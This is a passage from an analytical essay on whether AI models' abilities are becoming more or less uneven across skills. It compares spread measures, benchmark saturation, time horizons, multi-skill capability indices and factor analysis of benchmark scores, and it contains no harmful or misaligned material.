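| Vocabulary (184) | 176 | 3.03 | 183 | 4.81 |
| Algebra in text (39) | 18 | −0.15 | 38 | 3.25 |
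| Algebra in images (39) | 12 | −0.79 | 38 | 3.25 |
| Matching digits (18) | 12 | 0.65 | 18 | 3.61 |
| Reversing digits (18) | 7 | −0.43 | 18 | 3.61 |
| Sorting digits (18) | 11 | 0.43 | 18 | 3.61 |
| Sorting letters and digits (18) | 9 | 0.00 | 18 | 3.61 |
| Pattern completion (45) | 13 | −0.88 | 36 | 1.35 |
| Anomaly detection (49) | 26 | 0.12 | 39 | 1.32 |
| **Mean** | | 0.22 | | 3.16 |
| **Standard deviation** | | 1.10 | | 1.06 |

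The average score is far higher for the last model than for the first, but the spread is almost the same. The spread varied among the models in between.

| Gemini model | Spread in percentage points | Spread in log-odds | Lowest subtest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 19.4 | 1.10 | 28.9 |
| 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 1.15 | 28.2 |
| 2.5 Flash | 16.6 | 1.22 | 53.1 |
| 2.5 Pro | 15.3 | 1.33 | 62.2 |
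| 3.0 Flash | 9.8 | 1.03 | 69.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 1.06 | 79.6 |

The two scales give different results because percentage scores cannot exceed 100, which limits their spread as the average approaches 100. If a model's average score is m%, the standard deviation of its scores cannot be more than √[m × (100 − m)] percentage points. That maximum was 49.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which averaged 52.4%, and 22.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 94.9%. The actual spread was 39% of the maximum for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The spread shrank roughly in proportion to its maximum, as it would on almost any test that models come close to mastering.

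The fall in percentage points is still real. Someone who gives Gemini 3.1 Pro one problem of each kind will see more even results than with 1.5 Flash. But the fall is weak evidence for the transient view, because saturation alone could produce it.

### What the perfect scores hide

The log-odds result has its own weakness because it depends heavily on the four memory subtests where Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. A perfect score on 18 items becomes ln(18.5 ÷ 0.5), or 3.61, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97%. For a perfect score, this value depends only on the number of items, so 180 items would give 5.89. Vocabulary, where the model made one mistake in 184 items, therefore ranks above the four subtests where it made none.

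Gemini 3.1 Pro's true success rate on the memory subtests could be well above or somewhat below 97%. If it was 96% on all four, the model would get all 72 items right about 5% of the time, and the spread in log-odds would be 1.0. If it was 99.9%, full marks would be the normal result, and the spread would be 2.3. So the spread in log-odds might have stayed about level since Gemini 1.5 Flash, or it might have doubled. In percentage points, the spread would be 7.2 in the first case and 8.1 in the second, a small difference because 96% and 99.9% are only 3.9 points apart.

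The apparent drop in the log-odds spread after Gemini 2.5 Pro is doubtful for the same reason. That model already had full marks on three memory subtests, so log-odds on those subtests could not rise further, while log-odds on the visual subtests still could.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark will probably not be sensitive enough for future generations of models. Longer tests and harder items would help. Telling a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one takes at least hundreds of items, because the better model fails only one item in a thousand.

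### Which tasks count, and how much

Models scored near the maximum on the vocabulary subtest from the beginning. Its items were meant to get harder as the words got rarer, but rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones. There is a reasonable case for leaving this subtest out. There is also a case for combining the four memory subtests into one test of 72 items, since they measure similar abilities and otherwise make up nearly half of the result. The table shows how much these choices affect the result.

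| Subtests included | Percentage points, 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro | Log-odds, 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 19.4 to 8.1 | 1.10 to 1.06 |
| All except vocabulary | 12.7 to 8.4 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| Memory subtests combined | 22.1 to 8.9 | 1.31 to 1.45 |

The spread in percentage points falls in every case. In log-odds, it stays level when all nine subtests are included, rises slightly when the memory subtests count as one, and nearly doubles when vocabulary is left out. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the early model, was far better at vocabulary than at anything else, so including that subtest makes it look very uneven. On the other eight subtests, the early model was mediocre throughout, while the later one is excellent at six and good at two.

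A broader set of tasks shows yet another trend. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognitive ability into ten areas, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and weights each at 10%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. The table rescales each area's score to be out of 100.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
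|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Spread (standard deviation)** | 27 | 31 |

Here the spread rises even when measured in percentage points, from 27 to 31. GPT-4 was weak in most areas, so many of its scores were close together near zero. GPT-5 improved a great deal in some areas and not at all in three others. When scores rise from near the bottom of a bounded scale to near the top, they often spread out on the way up and converge as they approach the maximum. Two generations partway through that rise can't show whether the spread will grow or shrink in the long run.

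The rise also depends on a single area, long-term memory storage. Both models scored zero there because neither could store new long-term memories. Without that area, the spread hardly changes (26.7 for GPT-4 and 26.2 for GPT-5). If it counts double, the spread rises from 26.8 for GPT-4 to 34.1 for GPT-5.

How much that zero should count is debatable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights because a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only 10 points, even though it is hard to call such a system generally intelligent. If memory were given more weight for this reason, jaggedness would have increased between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But someone who considers a long context window or a searchable archive an adequate substitute for memory would give it less weight.

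A model also gets full marks once it reaches the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5's score of 100 in mathematics does not show how far it exceeds that level, so these scores omit even more of a model's superhuman strengths than scores clipped at C = 3 do.

Tasks can also be too broad to reveal unevenness. *GIM* (2026) tests models with problems that combine several kinds of thinking, then estimates each model's ability in seven categories on a common scale. Models that did well overall did well in nearly every category, and few results were far from the model's own average. Almost every model did better at following constraints, possibly because that category contained easier questions. These profiles look much more even than those from the AIQ Benchmark or *A Definition of AGI*. One likely reason is that the categories partly measure the same skills, since a problem that needs logic,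 knowledge and arithmetic is assigned to only one category. A model with a severe weakness in one narrow skill could still have an even profile.

### The problem of units

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, nobody knows which scale shows true differences in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares measuring ability with measuring temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%.

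Log-odds do not solve this, because they assume, without any measurement, that an improvement from 50% to 73% is about the same gain in ability as one from 95% to 98%. Other conversions from scores to ability can fit benchmark results just as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, relies on a similar assumption. Its zero and units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.00 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.48, but an earlier version of the index had GPT-5 at 2.7.

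Measuring ability in time has the same difficulty. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if ability is proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step was about 1.3 doublings.

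The spread is harder to measure than overall progress because scores on *different* tests must also be comparable. If a model gets 80% on two tests, its spread is zero, but it is clearly jagged if people average 95% on one and 60% on the other. The AIQ Benchmark has no human scores to reveal this, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues set its scale by the performance of models. Its spread therefore depends partly on how difficult they made each subtest. Morris and colleagues' z-scores deal with that problem, but they require good human data and still depend on how human scores are distributed.

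Some findings hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than 1.5 Flash on all nine subtests, so even the weak skills improved. The order of skills also changed. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at anomaly detection than at either kind of algebra, but 3.1 Pro is much worse at anomaly detection than at both kinds.

For practical decisions, the best scale depends on what someone wants to know.

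| Question | Suitable scale | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many more mistakes will the model make on one kind of task than on another? | Percentage points | Differences between very high success rates |
| Can someone trust the model with many steps in a row? | Log-odds or failure rates | Rare failures, unless the test is long |
| Does the model still trail people anywhere? | Human percentiles or clipped z-scores | How far it has passed people |
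| Are its best abilities pulling away from its worst? | A human-based scale with no upper limit | Weaknesses that no task on the test covers |

Anomaly detection and algebra in images show the difference between the first two rows. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 22 points higher at anomaly detection than at algebra, while 3.1 Pro scores 18 points higher at algebra, so the gap between the two skills has shrunk slightly. But if errors are independent, someone who needs ten correct answers in a row would succeed with 3.1 Pro about 77% of the time in algebra and only 10% of the time in anomaly detection. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the chance was below 1% for both. The newer model is therefore more jagged for this user, because it has made only one of the two jobs practical.

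Another approach looks at how success varies with difficulty instead of comparing skills. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models can have the same average even though one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Comparing subtest averages would miss this, yet failing at trivial tasks is precisely what makes a model seem jagged. They define a model's generality as 1 ÷ S, where S measures how widely its successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

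S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. As written, the formula penalises ability. Suppose a model succeeds at everything up to difficulty H and fails at everything beyond it, which is as regular as a model can be. Then S² = H³ ÷ 12, so a model that can handle tasks twice as difficult gets a generality score about 2.8 times lower. A useful version would need to separate how far a model's ability extends from how regularly it succeeds within that range.

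### Newer profiles

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no newer scores to show whether the rise in spread from one to the other has continued.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects results for a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very difficult mathematics, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores vary widely, but their standard deviation would not be a sound measure of how uneven the model's abilities are, because the tests have no common human baseline and benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that current models find hard. A low score may reflect when the test was written as much as the model's ability. The choice of harness can also determine whether a test looks like a weakness or a strength.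 On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, measured unevenness within a single field. They generated 50 new two-player card games with betting and had 12 models play over 40,000 matches against each other. They predicted each model's strength in every game from five properties of the game, such as how much a good move depends on what happens later. A model's "local jaggedness" is the standard deviation of the differences between its predicted and actual strengths. A high value means the model's strength jumps unpredictably between similar games.

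The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the most jagged, at 0.35. Qwen 3.5 came next at 0.17, and the leading models from the first round of the tournament were between 0.08 and 0.12. This fits the idea that better models are less jagged, at least within one kind of task. But the measure compares models only with each other, so a weakness that all 12 share would not show up in the results. The best models' scores may also be too close to the maximum to vary much. In the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as perfect play.

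Their method does have one clear advantage over the calculations for Gemini: it subtracts the variation caused by chance. Any model's results will differ from game to game through luck alone, which makes the model look more jagged than it is. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the models' strengths varied from game to game, relative to the overall differences between models, and found that about half of the apparent variation was noise. The same correction would matter a lot for the AIQ memory subtests because they are so short. By the usual approximation, the sampling variance of a perfect score on 18 items is about 2.05 in log-odds, larger than the whole variance across Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine subtests (1.13). The approximation is crude for perfect scores, but it confirms that the flat trend in log-odds is imprecise.

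Better comparisons with humans are starting to appear. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models from 23 families with human data from the original study of each cognitive task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing people and models on ten cognitive faculties and reporting where each model would rank among the people. The profiles it has published so far are all of hypothetical systems.

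Such profiles would show clearly whether a model is still worse than ordinary people at anything, but they would be less useful for tracking the spread, because a percentile stops rising once a model has beaten everyone in the sample. The second hypothetical system would have a flat profile even if it were slightly better than the best person at remembering a story and thousands of times better at mathematics.

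## Do weak skills improve more slowly than strong ones?

A model's scores at one moment can't show whether the gaps between its skills will narrow or widen. That depends on how fast each skill improves, which is called its scaling slope. In a comparison of nine benchmarks that METR published in July 2025, models were far worse at operating websites and desktop programs than at programming, but were improving at about the same rate in both. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly. Neither result suggests that a weak skill was catching up.

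### What to put on the horizontal axis

To see whether bigger training runs alone would fix a weakness, it is natural to plot models' scores against compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. But training methods also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. A chart that includes models from several years will therefore overstate the effect of compute, because some of the progress came from better methods.

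Plotting skill against release date avoids this problem because it captures the combined effect of money, data, methods and targeted fixes. Release date is the right axis for predicting when a skill will reach some level if current trends continue, but it doesn't show why the skill is improving.

The remaining option is an index of general capability, such as Epoch AI's, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, the essay that compared measuring ability with measuring temperature, gives the formula behind it:

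score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. α, which Epoch AI also calls a slope, describes the benchmark. When α is high, scores go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small rise in capability, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

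Plotting skills with an index on the horizontal axis removes the effect of the overall pace of progress, so a skill that rises faster than the index is gaining on the others. But the index comes from the same benchmarks, so the plot only shows how skills improve relative to each other. If some skills rise faster than average, others must rise more slowly, even in a year when every skill improves greatly.

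### Catching up and evening out

Economists who study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones distinguish two kinds of convergence. Beta-convergence means that poorer countries grow faster. Sigma-convergence means that the spread between countries, usually measured by the standard deviation, shrinks. For an AI model, beta-convergence would mean that weak skills improve faster than strong ones, as Gemini's algebra in pictures did when it caught up with its algebra in words. Sigma-convergence would mean that the spread of the model's scores shrinks.

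It is easy to assume that one brings the other. The invented example below uses a scale with no maximum.

| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| Planning events | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Writing software | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| Proving theorems | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| **Spread** | 20 | 35 | |

The two weak skills gain 70 points on average and the two strong ones gain 30, so there is beta-convergence. Yet the spread rises from 20 to 35, because developers found a way to train counting but nothing comparable for planning.

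The general rule follows from the variance, which is the square of the spread:

variance after = variance before + variance of the gains + 2 × covariance(starting score, gain)

The covariance is negative when weak skills gain more. Here it is −400, and the variance of the gains is 1,650, so the variance of the scores rises from 400 to 400 + 1,650 − 800 = 1,250. The spread falls only if weak skills catch up enough to outweigh the unevenness of the gains. It can't fall without some catching up, because the variance of the gains can't be negative.

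Weak skills must therefore improve faster than strong ones for the spread to shrink, but that alone doesn't guarantee it will. The faster improvement may also not be real. A skill that looked weak because of a bad draw of test questions will seem to improve on the next test. Economists call mistaking this for real catching up Galton's fallacy.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures different skills in the same unit, human working time. METR first estimated time horizons on software and research tasks, where they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

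To extend this to other fields, METR used existing benchmarks with published scores and some estimate of how long each task takes a person. It then fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
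| Tesla self-driving | Measured from the distance between driver interventions | About 20 months |

On a logarithmic chart, the time horizons for computer use and programming form roughly parallel lines, so the delay between them is roughly constant. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than another and both double every four months, the shorter one needs 5.6 doublings, or just under two years, to reach the longer one's present level. The ratio stays at 50 while the difference in minutes grows. METR estimates that computer use is about two years behind.

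If the lines converge, the delay is shrinking, and the weak skill will eventually catch up if the trends continue. The lines for programming and Tesla's software diverge, which means the delay is growing.

Even a skill that keeps falling further behind stronger ones can pass human level, as in Pueyo's sketch. Suppose a skill needs five more doublings to match people. At Tesla's rate of about 0.6 doublings a year, this takes a little over eight years. A skill that doubles every four months would double 25 times in that period. The slow skill would then match people, but the model would be far more uneven. Slow improvement is therefore evidence against a shrinking spread, but it does not rule out the claim that even the weakest skills will pass human level. A weak skill that stopped improving would count against that claim, but METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

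The evidence for each line is limited, though. Few of the domains had short horizons, and METR says it does not know whether such domains will catch up or stagnate. For the benchmark that tests computer use through screenshots, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how steeply success fell with task length. Inaccurate mouse clicks also appeared in more than 75% of the failures that the benchmark's creators examined. If clicking was holding back everything else, fixing it could have raised scores suddenly, and the earlier slope would have been a poor guide to later progress.

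Tesla is also a questionable proxy for self-driving. METR used reports from Tesla drivers, who may turn the software on only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the slow trend may reflect Tesla's approach rather than self-driving in general.

A more general problem is that benchmark tasks are unrepresentative. They tend to be easy to run and score, so developers can readily train on similar tasks. METR suspects that researchers also tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Benchmarks hardly cover management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. If the missing skills are improving slowly, rates of improvement vary more across skills than the published results show.

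In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

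### Knowledge and reasoning

The order of fast and slow skills can reverse when the horizontal axis changes. Work on knowledge and reasoning is the clearest case.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models of different sizes within the same series. Knowledge kept improving as models got bigger. Reasoning improved noticeably between about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only a little after that. Much of the early improvement came from less overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct answer after reasoning further. Once models had mostly stopped doing this, making them bigger did little more for their reasoning.

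*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Within a model family, knowledge scores rise more reliably with size than reasoning scores do, and the gains in reasoning vary more between families. Changes from one generation to the next can affect scores as much as size does. The researchers describe these patterns without claiming to explain them, because larger models also differ in their architecture, training data and fine-tuning.

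Scores by release date suggest that reasoning is catching up. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on-the-spot reasoning gained 70 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, while general knowledge gained 10. Knowledge had less room to rise, but that can't explain the jump in reasoning. Developers had changed how they trained models. A chart of scores against model size leaves out that change, so someone who looked only at size might conclude that reasoning will keep lagging.

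Skills may also differ in how much they depend on data. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding by Roberts and colleagues that knowledge-heavy tasks need more parameters, while reasoning-heavy tasks need more data. In its own experiments, models had to infer missing links in a network of facts. The best model size depended on the complexity of the network, and models larger than that did worse.

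Even when a single skill is plotted against a single axis, the trend may not be a straight line. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing attempts to predict a model's performance on a task from its pretraining loss, which is its error at predicting text. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. A slope from one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence of how the same skill will change in a larger model or under a different training method.

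### An index with four skills

A single index works only if models and people can be ranked on one line. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* found a problem with this assumption when it added human scores to Epoch's framework. Ordinary people get 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while highly educated people working outside their own field get 22% on the hardest part of GPQA, below the 25% they would get by guessing. Many models do worse than people on the puzzles and better on the science questions, so no single number can rank them correctly on both.

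In September 2026 the lab replaced the one number with four. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities, and each benchmark draws on them to different degrees:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the a's are the benchmark's weights on them, all positive. The difficulty d is the weighted total that gives a score halfway between guessing and perfect, and g is the score from guessing. On a four-option exam, g is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted total equals d would score 62.5%.

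The formula adds skills together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. This assumption is questionable for long tasks, where one unreliable step can ruin the whole job, as in Coey's arithmetic. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions predicted scores less accurately than the additive formula.

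The researchers derived the four skills from the calculation instead of choosing them beforehand. They then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Above average people, roughly level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
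| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software work), Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Below people, but without any test of leading models | None |

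There are nine human tiers, including two for high-school students. The forecasts extend the record-setting models' recent rate of improvement on each skill, measured over a year and a half. If they are right, models will pass the best people on the weakest of the three skills with a forecast in mid-2028. That would support the claim that the floor passes human level, at least for skills this broad. It would be little evidence about the spread, because the lab's four skills have no common unit and scientific ability may have moved much further ahead by then.

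The lead in science needs qualification. The lab gives probabilities of 85% to 95% that models have passed each human tier, but thinks this reflects how widely models can recall facts more than an ability to do research. It places every model since 2023 above the human tiers in science, even though models that got only about half of GPQA right, like those in Toner's example, were well behind the 81% that experts score on its hardest part. This is probably because experts did poorly on some of the other tests, such as one of hazardous chemistry on which they scored 43%, which lowered the whole expert tier.

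#### How much of this comes from assumptions?

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has scores on about six benchmarks. Many different sets of skills can explain so few scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets.

The lab therefore added two priors, which are assumptions that the calculation starts from. The first is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second is that each release in a model family probably improves on the previous one, by more if more time has passed. The data can override only the second.

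With both priors, all ten runs found the same four skills. The lab also tested how well each version predicted withheld scores. The final version beat the one-number index by about 1,000 points and the version with four skills and no priors by 107, on a scale based on the log probability given to each score. The ordering of people didn't improve predictions by itself, so nearly all of the 107-point gain depended on adding the expectation about model families.

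That expectation is reasonable, but it makes it harder to measure how fast a skill improves. When a new model has few scores on a skill, part of its apparent improvement comes from the assumption that new models improve. The lab limits this effect by forecasting mainly from models whose abilities it can estimate well, and by making no forecast for the older question-answering tests, on which no leading model has a score.

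The ten runs also fell into two groups. Six produced the forecasts in the table. The other four found the same skills and fit the scores equally well, but placed the human tiers much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on puzzles. In those four runs, models are about to pass every human tier at agentic work but are still below average people on puzzles. The forecast dates shift by a few months to years depending on which group is right.

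Better human data would help most with agentic work. The lab had only a handful of human scores for setting the tiers there, and none came from the three benchmarks that define the skill most clearly. Some of the other human baselines are also limited. The "average human" on one visual test is based on three volunteers, and the "skilled generalist" on a mathematics test is a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics.

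So the index gives fairly good evidence that AI models have different strengths from people, and much weaker evidence about how fast those differences are changing.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks have the advantage of fixed tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead examines the real work the company's researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results, which are estimates of how often agents finish without human help.

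Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring. Both skills belong to AI engineering, a narrow field where developers have strong reasons to want good agents. Because the figures cover a single period, they show the gap between the two skills but not how fast either was improving.

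OpenAI reports a trend for tasks of different lengths. Models are weaker at longer tasks, and whether performance on these is catching up with performance on shorter ones depends on how one measures the gain.

| Human time needed | March | October | Gain in percentage points | Odds of success multiplied by | Failures fell by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.9 | 30% |
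| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 3.6 | 25% |

The shorter and longer tasks improved almost equally in percentage points. The longer tasks improved faster when measured by odds, and the shorter ones improved faster when measured by the share of failures avoided. The gap between them could therefore be reported as steady, narrowing or widening from the same four numbers.

The same data give very different time horizons depending on the success rate required. Suppose the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, and that success varies with task length along a curve like METR's. From March to October, the length of task that agents complete half the time then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, while the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data,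 but a user who needs reliability could see little progress while one who can accept a 50% success rate sees a great deal.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the stricter requirement of 80% success. METR's benchmark results, extrapolated to September 2026, give a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts the horizon in OpenAI's own work at about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. He also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. On his reading, models are weak at messy real work, and their performance on it is falling further behind their performance on clean benchmark tasks.

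Some of that gap may have other causes. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and nobody measured a model completing tasks that long. If researchers sometimes assign impossible tasks or leave out necessary information, agents will fail at even short tasks, and the 80% horizon will stay low even as the agents improve. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They might give agents harder work as their trust grows, which would hide some progress, or learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

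### How the period and the test distort slopes

A slope also depends on which years are included. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but possibly every four months in 2024 alone. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one. If one researcher fits programming data from 2019 onward and another fits computer-use data from 2024 onward, their slopes may differ only because of the dates.

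Trends measured over short periods, by contrast, rest on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 took place between time horizons of one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. A developer whose model happened to do well on a few of them could noticeably steepen the trend.

Saturation is harder to spot because it can create the appearance of a trend where there is none. In the invented example below, two skills each improve by one unit of ability a year on the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula, and the weak skill always stays four units behind the strong one.

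| Year | Strong skill | Weak skill | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 |

A researcher who studied the first two years would find the weak skill falling behind, while one who studied the last two would find it catching up rapidly. Time horizons have the same problem. On GPQA, METR found that the best models did hardly any worse on long questions than on short ones, so it could no longer measure their horizons reliably.

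Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can also change how fast scores rise. Lewis notes that designers pick tasks that can distinguish between current and near-future models. If new tests cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, scores will climb faster even if models improve at the same rate. Epoch's method can separate this effect from faster model improvement only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness.

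Measuring delays avoids part of this difficulty. In the example, the weak skill trails the strong one by four years at both 50% and 88%, and any scale that keeps the scores in the same order gives the same delay. For real skills, researchers can record when models pass the same human tier on each one. If computer use trailed programming by two years at the level of an average person, but by only six months at the level of an expert, it would be catching up whatever the units. This comparison requires the same groups of people to take both tests, and tests that models have not already passed when the measurements begin.

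## Do failures cluster or scatter?

If a model's weaknesses share a few causes, one improvement could remove many of them, but one unsolved problem could also make them all last. If the causes are unrelated, developers have to fix each weakness separately or wait for general progress to remove it. Scores on whole benchmarks are so strongly correlated that one or two numbers account for most of the differences between models. But the methods behind this result miss any weakness that all models share, and studies of individual questions have found more mixed results.

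### Finding the dimensions in a table of scores

Principal component analysis summarises a table of scores using as few numbers per model as possible. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between models. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Here is an invented example with four models and four tests.

| Model | Year | Algebra | Science questions | Reading charts | Counting objects |
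|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 2023 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 85 | 60 | 55 |

The models differ mainly in overall level, which adds or subtracts 20 points on every test. Each model also leans towards text or pictures, which adds 10 points on the two tests of that kind and subtracts 10 on the other two. Variance is the average squared deviation, so the overall level contributes 20² = 400 to the variance of each test and the lean contributes 10² = 100. The first component weights all four tests equally, so it measures general ability, and it explains 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, of the variance. The second has positive weights for the text tests and negative weights for the picture tests, and explains the other 20%.

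Factor analysis, a closely related method, assumes that a few unobserved abilities produce the scores. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test, including noise. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, after noticing that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores.

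Even random scores produce components, because some tests will agree by chance. The standard check is parallel analysis. Researchers shuffle the scores within each test, which destroys any real relationship between tests, and rerun the analysis. They do this thousands of times and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95% of the shuffled tables.

In one of Krakauer's analyses, which covered nine models and six tests, the second component explained as much variance as 1.49 average tests. This could easily be noise, because one shuffled table in twenty had a second component of 1.92 or more. An older rule, which keeps any component above 1, would have kept it. The first component can also be large by chance in a small sample. With seven models and five tests, it explained at least 58% of the variance in one shuffled table in twenty.

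### Why models from different years mislead

Across all four models in the invented table, algebra and chart reading have a correlation of 0.6. But within each year, the model that is better at algebra is worse at reading charts. The correlation comes entirely from the 2025 models being better at everything.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. This small gap is weak evidence that skills barely cluster by subject. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on few shared models and that some benchmarks cover a long period. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

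One remedy is to compare only models from the same generation. Another is to subtract each test's trend over time and check whether models that score above the trend on one test also do so on others. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five tests. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but parallel analysis still supported a single factor, so release dates don't fully explain the general factor.

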